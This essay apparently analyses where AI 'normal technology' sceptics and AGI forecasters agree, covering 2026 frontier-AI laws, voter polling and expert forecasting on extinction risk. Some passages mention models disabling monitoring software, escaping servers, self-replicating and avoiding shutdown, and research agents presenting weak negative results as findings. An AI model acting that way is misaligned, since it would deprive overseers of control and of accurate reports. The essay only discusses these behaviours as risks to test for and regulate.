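The first two points are conditional. AI will be a normal technology if strong AGI does not arrive, but not if it arrives soon. Both sides can accept them without agreeing on how likely strong AGI is.

Let *a* be the probability someone gives to strong AGI arriving by 2030, *h* the probability they give to radical upheaval if it does, and *l* the probability if it doesn't. Their overall probability of upheaval is *ah* + (1 − *a*)*l*. If two people agree on *h* and *l* but not on *a*, their overall probabilities differ by (*a*₁ − *a*₂)(*h* − *l*).

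By the time of the essay, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, which means he gave it about a 50% chance of arriving by then. On the podcast, Narayanan put the chance at no more than 1% for a similar definition and date. If both put the chance of upheaval at 95% with strong AGI and 5% without it, their overall estimates are 50% and about 6%, a difference of 44 points. If they were less sure that strong AGI mattered, and said 60% and 40%, the difference would be only 10 points. Their disagreement about AGI therefore matters more when both sides firmly accept the essay's first two points.

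Narayanan and Kapoor do concede that their view will have failed, or will no longer be useful, if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade. But the two sides may not agree on whether this has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, so an impressive model in a laboratory would not be enough to convince them.

Timing also made it easier to agree on the fourth point, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, so he could hardly have agreed. Seven months later his median was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, and all three could agree, though the essay says "only barely". Part of the common ground therefore came from one side revising its forecasts, which that side attributed to events and a better model. This agreement could have disappeared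 if the next revision had gone the other way.

### Common ground without a middle ground

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published two months before the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views. They see each as a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence support one another, so someone who combines parts of both risks contradiction.

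Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from an exchange with Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*. They had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that evolution had no particular reason to make human brains as good as possible at forecasting. But Narayanan and Kapoor use "human ability" to mean what people can do with their tools, including AI, not with their brains alone. They read Alexander's reply several times and still could not work out exactly where they agreed with it.

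This is compatible with the joint essay, because two people can agree on policies without either moving towards the other's view of the future. Narayanan and Kapoor consider common ground on policy more important than agreement on beliefs. They also prefer moderated conversations to written rebuttals, because each side can ask what the other means and then edit the conversation before it becomes public.

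But they overstate how hard it is to hold a position in between. A listener who can't decide between the two views may give each a weight of one half, which with the figures above yields about a 25% chance of strong AGI by 2030. That estimate is coherent even if no single theory produces it. There are also intermediate theories. Toner and colleagues describe one in which AI makes research much faster, but researchers keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. In another, automation keeps increasing but AI's abilities level off early.

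Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can accept their case for slow economic change without accepting their case that AI will be easy to control. So people who leave a debate agreeing with parts of both sides are not necessarily confused.

### How the shared forecasts fared in 2026

The forecast about benchmarks has largely held. According to the essay, AI might match or beat experts by 2027 or 2028 on all the benchmarks in the technical reports for three leading 2025 models. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that models had started to reach the top of most major benchmarks by April 2026.

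Kapoor and colleagues point out that high scores do not show whether AI can ship a real product or deal with a government bureaucracy.

The forecast about everyday tasks is harder to judge because it was so cautious that almost no result could refute it. None of the six would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably do things like book a flight to Paris, the essay's example. An agent that usually books the right flight but sometimes books the wrong one would still fit the forecast.

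Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but a person had to step in once because of the kind of mundane failure the essay describes. The agent had forgotten where certain login details were.

The six expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Whether that forecast comes true depends on what counts as independent discovery. AI has already contributed to new mathematics. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that uses a language model to search for better algorithms, produced improvements on mathematical and computing tasks. A program could score every attempt at the tasks where it succeeded, so these results don't show that AI can choose its own questions.

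The two sides were close on this question even when they wrote separately. One of the *AI 2027* authors, commenting on a sceptic's list of forecasts, *My AI predictions for 2027*, agreed that AI would probably still not produce important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027, except by accident. A listener may reasonably give more weight to a forecast that opponents share, though both sides could be wrong.

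Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that no program can score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as findings. The original researchers graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

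This was a small test, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose view the result seems to favour, helped run it. A second model failed in much the same ways on one of the questions, but stronger models have come out since.

The result also fits the other side's view. On the podcast in 2024, Kokotajlo had predicted a stage when AI would write code very well but lack "research taste", running uninformative experiments or misreading the results. He expected companies to fix that weakness through training, after which AI would take over research completely. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to the same weakness as a lasting bottleneck. AlphaEvolve's results divide them in the same way, because a program can score an algorithm but cannot judge whether a research question was worth asking. One side will expect the success to spread to messier work, while the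 other will say that AI has mastered the part that is easy to check. Toner and colleagues had warned that, for this reason, new data might not settle the dispute.

There is also some evidence against the first forecast. The essay said that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and would not work autonomously for long periods. The research agents worked for most of six days, though not very well.

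### Do the shared policies depend on the forecasts?

The six chose measures that they thought sensible in any future. Audits and government expertise help with misuse and ordinary failures if AI progresses slowly, and also provide warning of worse problems if it progresses quickly. So if the forecast about science turns out to be wrong, neither side will have a reason to withdraw its support.

Faster progress would make the eleventh point more urgent. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. They believed the companies were close to fully automating AI research. If they are right, a secret intelligence explosion could happen much sooner than the essay's forecasts implied.

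Agreement on the tenth point, which supports the spread of AI, is less secure. On the podcast, Kokotajlo was comfortable with wide access to AI before AGI because it would keep power from a small group, but he expected very different problems after AGI. If strong AGI came early, he might stop supporting this point while Narayanan and Kapoor continued to.

The two sides could similarly come to disagree on the sixth point. Both want research on alignment and on other means of control, but the *AI 2027* team expects those other means to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it would put more and more weight on alignment.

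The eleven points also leave out the most contentious measures: a pause, a licence to train models and a limit on their capabilities. By September 2026, the public argument was largely about whether to slow AI down, and the essay offers no common position on that question. It also leaves open how strict audits should be, which somebody has to decide when agreement on testing becomes law.

### How much depends on who is invited

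The London debate, the podcast and the essay all involved people willing to look for agreement, or at least to take their opponents seriously. The podcast and the essay are also not fully independent cases, because Kokotajlo and Narayanan took part in both. By September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had held eight to ten moderated conversations in a year, so they had plenty of practice at understanding the other side.

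Narayanan and Kapoor are not typical opponents of the extinction argument. Narayanan told Mounk that they are not AI sceptics and have long advised policymakers on how to respond to AI. The Georgetown workshop drew on a wider range of people, from companies, government, universities and civil society. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for now. But people who attend a day-and-a-half workshop on the automation of AI research are more likely than most to think that it matters.

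The choice of speakers can have a large effect on how much they agree. Suppose an organiser has ten possible opponents of the extinction argument, six of whom favour compulsory testing. Two picked at random will both favour it only a third of the time (6/10 × 5/9). If the organiser picks from the people most willing to discuss safety policy, and those happen to be the six, both speakers will already favour it.

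Harrison's caveat about accelerationists is therefore plausible, but it applies to some kinds of agreement more than others. If Marc Andreessen had taken Stilgoe's place in London, the speakers would probably have disagreed about regulation, but they would still have agreed that AI could transform society and might have agreed that it is advancing extremely fast. An audience that hears only one pair of speakers may mistake their agreement for a consensus among experts.

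## Does agreement on misuse and model testing last when laws are written?

The speakers at the 2024 London debate broadly agreed on evaluations. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and members of Congress have drafted federal ones. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, believes disclosure and third-party audits could move quickly because large developers and safety advocates both support them.

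### What people can mean by "evaluations"

Evaluation-based regulation makes developers' duties depend on tests, audits or reports of what their models can do. Lawmakers have to decide what developers must test for, who does the testing, who sees the results and what happens if they are bad.

Suppose a company has just trained a new model. To check for misuse, testers might measure whether a novice gets further towards making a pathogen with the model's help than with a search engine. To check for loss of control, they might give the model a routine task and see whether it disables its monitoring software. The testers could be the company's staff, a firm it pays or a government institute. They might publish the result, send it to an agency in confidence or show it only to the company's managers. If the result is bad, the law might require a public summary, demand better safeguards or let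 an official stop the release.

Two people who both favour evaluations can disagree on all of these points. One may want companies to test for bioweapons and publish a summary, while the other wants government inspectors to test for deception and block any model that fails.

But people with different worries can also sincerely back the same test. If a company measures how well its model can break into computer networks, someone worried only about misuse will want the result because criminals might exploit that skill. Someone worried about loss of control will want it because the model might use the skill to escape from the company's servers.

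Among people who agree that misuse and model testing matter, disagreement is more likely to be about the remedy. Refusing suspicious requests from customers may stop criminals, but it does not stop a model from acting on its own. A test required for release could also come too late, because a model could escape control while the company is still using it internally.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers both worries. Its text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime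 such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Somebody who dismisses extinction as science fiction can support this law because it covers incidents far smaller than extinction.

The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses dangerous capabilities and responds to them. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally. The company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.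 Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

The company therefore chooses the tests, arranges them and decides what counts as a bad result. If a model does badly, the company has to do what it promised in its own framework, but the law gives no official the power to stop the release. Anthropic's compliance plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

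The California Legislature's analysis lists the bill's sponsors as Encode and the Secure AI Project, which campaign on AI safety, and Economic Security California Action, an economic-justice group. Newsom had vetoed another AI safety bill a year earlier. Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the new bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, but said it would prefer federal rules (Anthropic, 2025). Other developers had pushed for significant changes before the bill passed, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

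New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill. It required annual safety reviews and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Anthropic complained that some key definitions were too broad or unclear. Governor Kathy Hochul made a similar objection and proposed replacing the bill with a near copy of California's law. Legislators negotiated to restore some stronger terms, and the final law kept the 72-hour deadline. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million.

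Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which follows the California and New York template but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to NBC News figures repeated by the website anintent. Legislators had amended it to address concerns from Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the state's emergency agency, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments clarified who is qualified to audit, what an audit covers and how auditors protect company secrets.

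The law firm Cooley (2026) says the audit moves companies from documenting how they manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work as intended. The auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year without showing that its model is safe.

Agreement on testing lasted in these three states, but it became narrower. In London, Adams had wanted evaluations to cover discrimination as well as weapons. California's SB 53 leaves discrimination out of its definition of catastrophic risk. A biased hiring system could harm millions of applicants and still not meet that definition, because it could do so without injuring anybody or damaging any property. New York and Illinois closely followed California's definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

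A similar bill failed in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed public safety plans and incident reports for large developers, and child protection plans for chatbots. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

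### The federal bills

In July 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would judge whether each developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the bill, risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill would also let the government suspend a model.

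Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, called the bill "meaningfully better" than an earlier draft, in a statement that Capitol Releases carried. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considered it the most promising proposal so far, partly because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

On 16 October, Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The table compares this bill with the FRONTIER Act. The description of Anthropic's bill comes from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and that of the FRONTIER Act from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

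| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at stake before the government can stop a model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Time for outside assessors to report imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Status of assessors | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Registered with the Commerce Department |
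| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| State rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overridden | Overridden |

The two bills agree on the value of outside assessment and on the threshold for catastrophic harm, but safety advocates called Anthropic's draft too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects their reactions, which mostly concern the last three rows of the table.

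Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI viewed the draft more favourably than most but thought licensing was the bare minimum. Without it, Bullock argued, auditors would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless it identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a reason to report safety problems. Anthropic's draft would only have stopped companies from tying an evaluator's pay to the outcome, which would not prevent them from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time.

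The power to stop a model caused more anger. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop one with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, which the developer could challenge. Anthropic wanted the department to go to court first. Calvin objected that officials would have to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Soares said the draft would make it even harder for a court to restrict an AI that threatened all humanity.

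Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. Mowshowitz quotes the reply in full in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock thought a weaker emergency power could make sense even to someone who takes safety seriously, if they feared a president would use the power against a company he disliked. Anthropic had some reason to fear this, because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

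Disagreement about extinction matters for halting a model in a way that it doesn't for publishing a report. If halting a safe model costs *H* and failing to halt a dangerous one costs *F*, halting is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds *H*/(*H* + *F*). Suppose a needless halt costs $1 billion. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would cost $10 billion should halt the model only if the probability of danger is above about 9%, while someone who thinks it would cost $10 trillion should halt it at anything above about 0.01%. If a test leaves a 1% chance of disaster, the second person would want to halt the model and the first wouldn't, even if they agree on the result. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would face the same difficulty when weighing a model's benefits against its risks.

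The proposal to override state law had already caused a dispute in June, when Obernolte and Trahan released their earlier draft. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling, as Roll Call (2026) reported. Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, so critics of its October draft accused it of not meeting its own standard. Cimino conceded that the language on state powers needed revision and said Anthropic was also working on ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

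Safety advocates sometimes accept one level of government overriding another. SB 53, which Encode sponsored, overrides rules on catastrophic risk that California's cities and counties adopted from 2025 onwards. It also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule. The disagreement is largely about whether the replacement is at least as strong as the rules it overrides.

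In November, Trahan released a revised summary under which state laws with stronger protections would survive. This meets Carson's objection but removes much of what industry hoped to gain from a federal law, since companies could still face different rules in different states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raises the questions of what industry would trade for a single national standard and whether a federal floor would leave it with the same patchwork of state rules.

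Anthropic and Soares both warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagreed over Anthropic's draft about who should be able to stop a model and on what evidence. The dispute therefore did not follow the usual lines of the extinction debate. David Sacks attacked the draft from the other direction, arguing that a lower threshold for regulation could cover much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

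### What voters said they wanted

Most Americans say they support testing AI models. In a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, reported by RCR Wireless News, 79% supported government certification to evaluate whether AI models break regulations, have security vulnerabilities or make biased decisions. Support was 84% among Republicans and 81% among Democrats. Independents must have been less supportive, since the overall figure is lower than either party's. If they made up a fifth of the sample and each party two fifths, about 65% of them would have agreed. The survey also found that 78% supported government audits of AI already in use, with companies required to fix any problems.

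The certification question included bias, which SB 53 leaves out, and did not mention extinction or loss of control. Its result therefore does not measure support for the state laws.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies in June 2026. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports these results:

| Options offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
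|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards, or a ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required government review of the most capable models, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |

The standards option combined misuse with loss of control by requiring companies to prevent their models from being used to make bioweapons and from evading human control. In a separate question, 71% of respondents overall and 72% in each party supported mandatory safety testing before release.

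People are less likely to agree out of politeness when they have to choose between options than when they respond to a single statement, but their answer depends heavily on the alternative offered. Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and only 21% when it was mandatory standards, so a campaigner could accurately quote either figure. The institute also recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join, and its margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't account for any difference between those people and other voters.

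Agreement with a short description shows that many voters in both parties are open to an idea, at least before they have heard a campaign against it. That matters to a legislator deciding whether to propose a bill. But the same voters might not support the bill once they knew who chose the auditors or what happened to a model that failed. In the institute's survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, but the question did not specify a mechanism, so Calvin and Cimino could both have answered yes.

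Survey results on overriding state law also depend heavily on wording. A 2025 survey for TechNet, a technology industry group, found that most voters preferred a national framework to regulation led by the states. The AI Policy Institute found that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. But the most popular answer in its survey, at 50%, was to let states regulate until Congress passes a law, which someone who eventually wants a national framework could easily choose.

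In a larger experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or companies, and worked at either national or international level. Proposals that put safety first had a 12-point advantage over those that favoured innovation. The choices between government and company control and between national and international rules each made only about a quarter as much difference. In the United States, people preferred safety and government control but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Left–right ideology did not shape preferences on any of the three questions. People agreed more strongly about the purpose of regulation than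 about who should carry it out, a question that also divided the supporters of testing in Washington.

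## Why does disagreement about extinction survive long argument between experts?

The likelihood of a catastrophe should affect how readily a government stops an AI model, but experts' estimates of that likelihood can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. In 2023, researchers tested whether two months of argument would bring experts with high and low estimates closer together.

### Eight weeks of argument

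The Forecasting Research Institute measured the disagreement in a 2022 tournament. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments and had too many other questions to answer, so the institute tried again with a smaller group that discussed only AI.

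*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second project, an adversarial collaboration that ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would settle the matter. The journal Risk Analysis published their article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in December 2025.

The 11 participants "concerned" about AI were safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the tournament. All the participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion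 a year, for at least a million years. This definition of existential risk is narrower than the usual one because it leaves out a future in which AI permanently rules over a large human population.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with experts on AI risk.

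The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the discussions, about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Five of the sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The arguments therefore probably had a smaller effect than the change in the medians suggests.

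Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main explanation. In a final survey, the concerned participants correctly listed the sceptics' main arguments, which were that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern rests on theory. The sceptics could explain why alignment is difficult and why companies might cut corners. But as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out, they left out the argument that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, which came first on the concerned group's own list.

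### The search for a crux

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would consider the risk of catastrophe if it happened.

In principle, resolving one crux can settle a dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine that Alice puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether the growth has happened, they will almost agree.

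No real question came close to this. The best one was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This question was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair with the median result, whom they call Blake and Yael.

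| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimated risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimated risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If the testers find the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If the testers don't find them, Yael will relax a little and the gap will narrow. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two forecasts into a 22% chance that the testers find the abilities. With that probability, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, 1 point less than before. On their logarithmic measure, the reduction is 1.2 points, about 5% of the disagreement.

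The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but thought there was only a 1% chance of having to. Sceptics could not consistently have expected to move far, because a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Somebody at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of being at 1% or above in 2030, since a 10% chance of being at 1% is enough to bring the average to 0.1%.

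Many popular topics of debate were poor cruxes. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would by 2030 require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the sceptics gave 10%. But the median person in each group said that such a law would not change their estimate of the risk. AI progress in mathematics would not have mattered much either. If AI solved novel mathematical problems, as it has since done, the median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% instead of about 24%, and the median sceptic at 0.12% instead of 0.10%.

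Each group said it would learn most from a change of mind among people like its own members. The sceptics chose a question about whether superforecasters would become much more worried, and the concerned group chose one about whether leading alignment researchers would become much less worried. The median sceptic would give no weight to a change of mind among the alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that the groups are merely deferring to people like themselves, since when someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, it suggests they have seen good evidence. Still, evidence that convinces one side's experts may not convince the other side.

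These conditional estimates are fragile. One question concerned two incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk after such incidents was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a version of it. The second figure was lower than their estimate without the incidents. They also said particular policies would make little difference, but several of them then lowered their estimates because of the political response to GPT-4. The search for cruxes therefore shows what the participants expected to change their minds, which may not be what would change them.

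### Agreement about the next thousand years

Both groups expected that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. Their disagreement therefore differs from Kokotajlo and Narayanan's, which is largely about when such AI will arrive. If catastrophe requires such AI, the medians imply that the concerned group put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 23% once the AI exists, and the sceptics at about 0.13%.

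The sceptics expected the last few per cent of tasks to take much longer, and thought that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and three sceptics said it would never happen.

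At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being because of AI. These are the median estimates for each period:

| When such an outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
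| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Medians need not add up to 100%.)

Over a thousand years, the concerned group therefore gave about a 40% chance of at least one such outcome, and the sceptics about 30%. Both groups do agree that AI could end very badly, which a debate on extinction by 2100 would conceal. But most of the risk the sceptics see lies in distant centuries, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts that far ahead. The agreement also depends on including outcomes less severe than extinction. The concerned group gave a 32% chance of AI killing more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%.

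Some sceptics did not find their own low estimates reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. A listener who takes a low estimate as a sign of indifference would misjudge these people.

### What counts as good evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that much of the dispute comes from different views about how to predict the future in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely unfold as predicted. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics therefore thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would kill everybody, while the concerned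 group thought it extraordinary to claim that humans would survive alongside something much more intelligent.

One reader of the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because it was predicting a break with history, and so had to explain why the future would be different. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade forecasters with a good record is strong evidence against it.

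That reply depends on how far superforecasters' good record carries over to AI. Most evidence for their skill comes from geopolitical questions settled within about two years. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave 2035 as the year they expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and the specialists gave 2030. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that later occurred.

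These errors weaken the case for deferring to superforecasters on AI, but they don't show that the concerned group is right about extinction. The specialists also expected slower progress than occurred, and someone can underestimate AI's future abilities and still be right that people will keep it under control.

People can also produce different numbers from the same knowledge. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that held the 2025 workshop, gives the example of a die with one side that certainly has a star and three more that might. Someone asked how confident they are of rolling a star could reasonably say one in six, but if asked whether a star could come up, they might note that four of the six sides could have one. This kind of ignorance is a bigger problem in forecasting AI than in rolling dice, and may explain some of the gap between the groups. It is unlikely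 to explain most of it, because the groups also disagreed about specific matters such as how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals.

### Where arguments part ways on a podcast

The adversarial collaboration involved only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. Koçak and colleagues instead looked for the source of the dispute in what guests said on Lex Fridman's podcast.

Two language models independently analysed a summary of each guest's views on AI, and a third compared their answers and produced the final version. They identified the guest's conclusions, then the premises behind each one, including unstated ones, and sorted the premises into five types: current or past facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. For example, Yampolskiy's claim that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves is a forecast, while LeCun's claim that a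 personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages is causal.

The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. If one person could not hold both conclusions, the models identified the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a root disagreement if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others. Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises, the share expected if speakers were equally likely to clash over any premise.

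| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the remaining few per cent. Forecasts stand out most, since speakers disagreed about them more than twice as often as their number would suggest. In LeCun's dispute with Yampolskiy, seven disagreements could be traced to three underlying ones. The first was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of the others followed from it. The other two underlying disagreements were whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether society's record of coping with new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

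In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, Eugenia Kuyda and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman disagreed about whether contact with a machine can be as valuable as contact with a person. Kuyda argued on the podcast that AI companions can relieve loneliness, and Huberman did not dispute the evidence that loneliness had fallen. No forecast could settle their disagreement. About a third of the disagreements in this debate were about value judgements, but the sample was too small to show that this was more than expected.

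### How far to trust the labels

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains of reasoning that the models extracted from guests' arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check the models' comparisons between guests, which are less certain. On existential risk, both models found the conflict that ended up in the final results 74% of the time, and both also placed it on the same premises 60% of the time. When they found the same conflict, they agreed on its type in 85% of cases.

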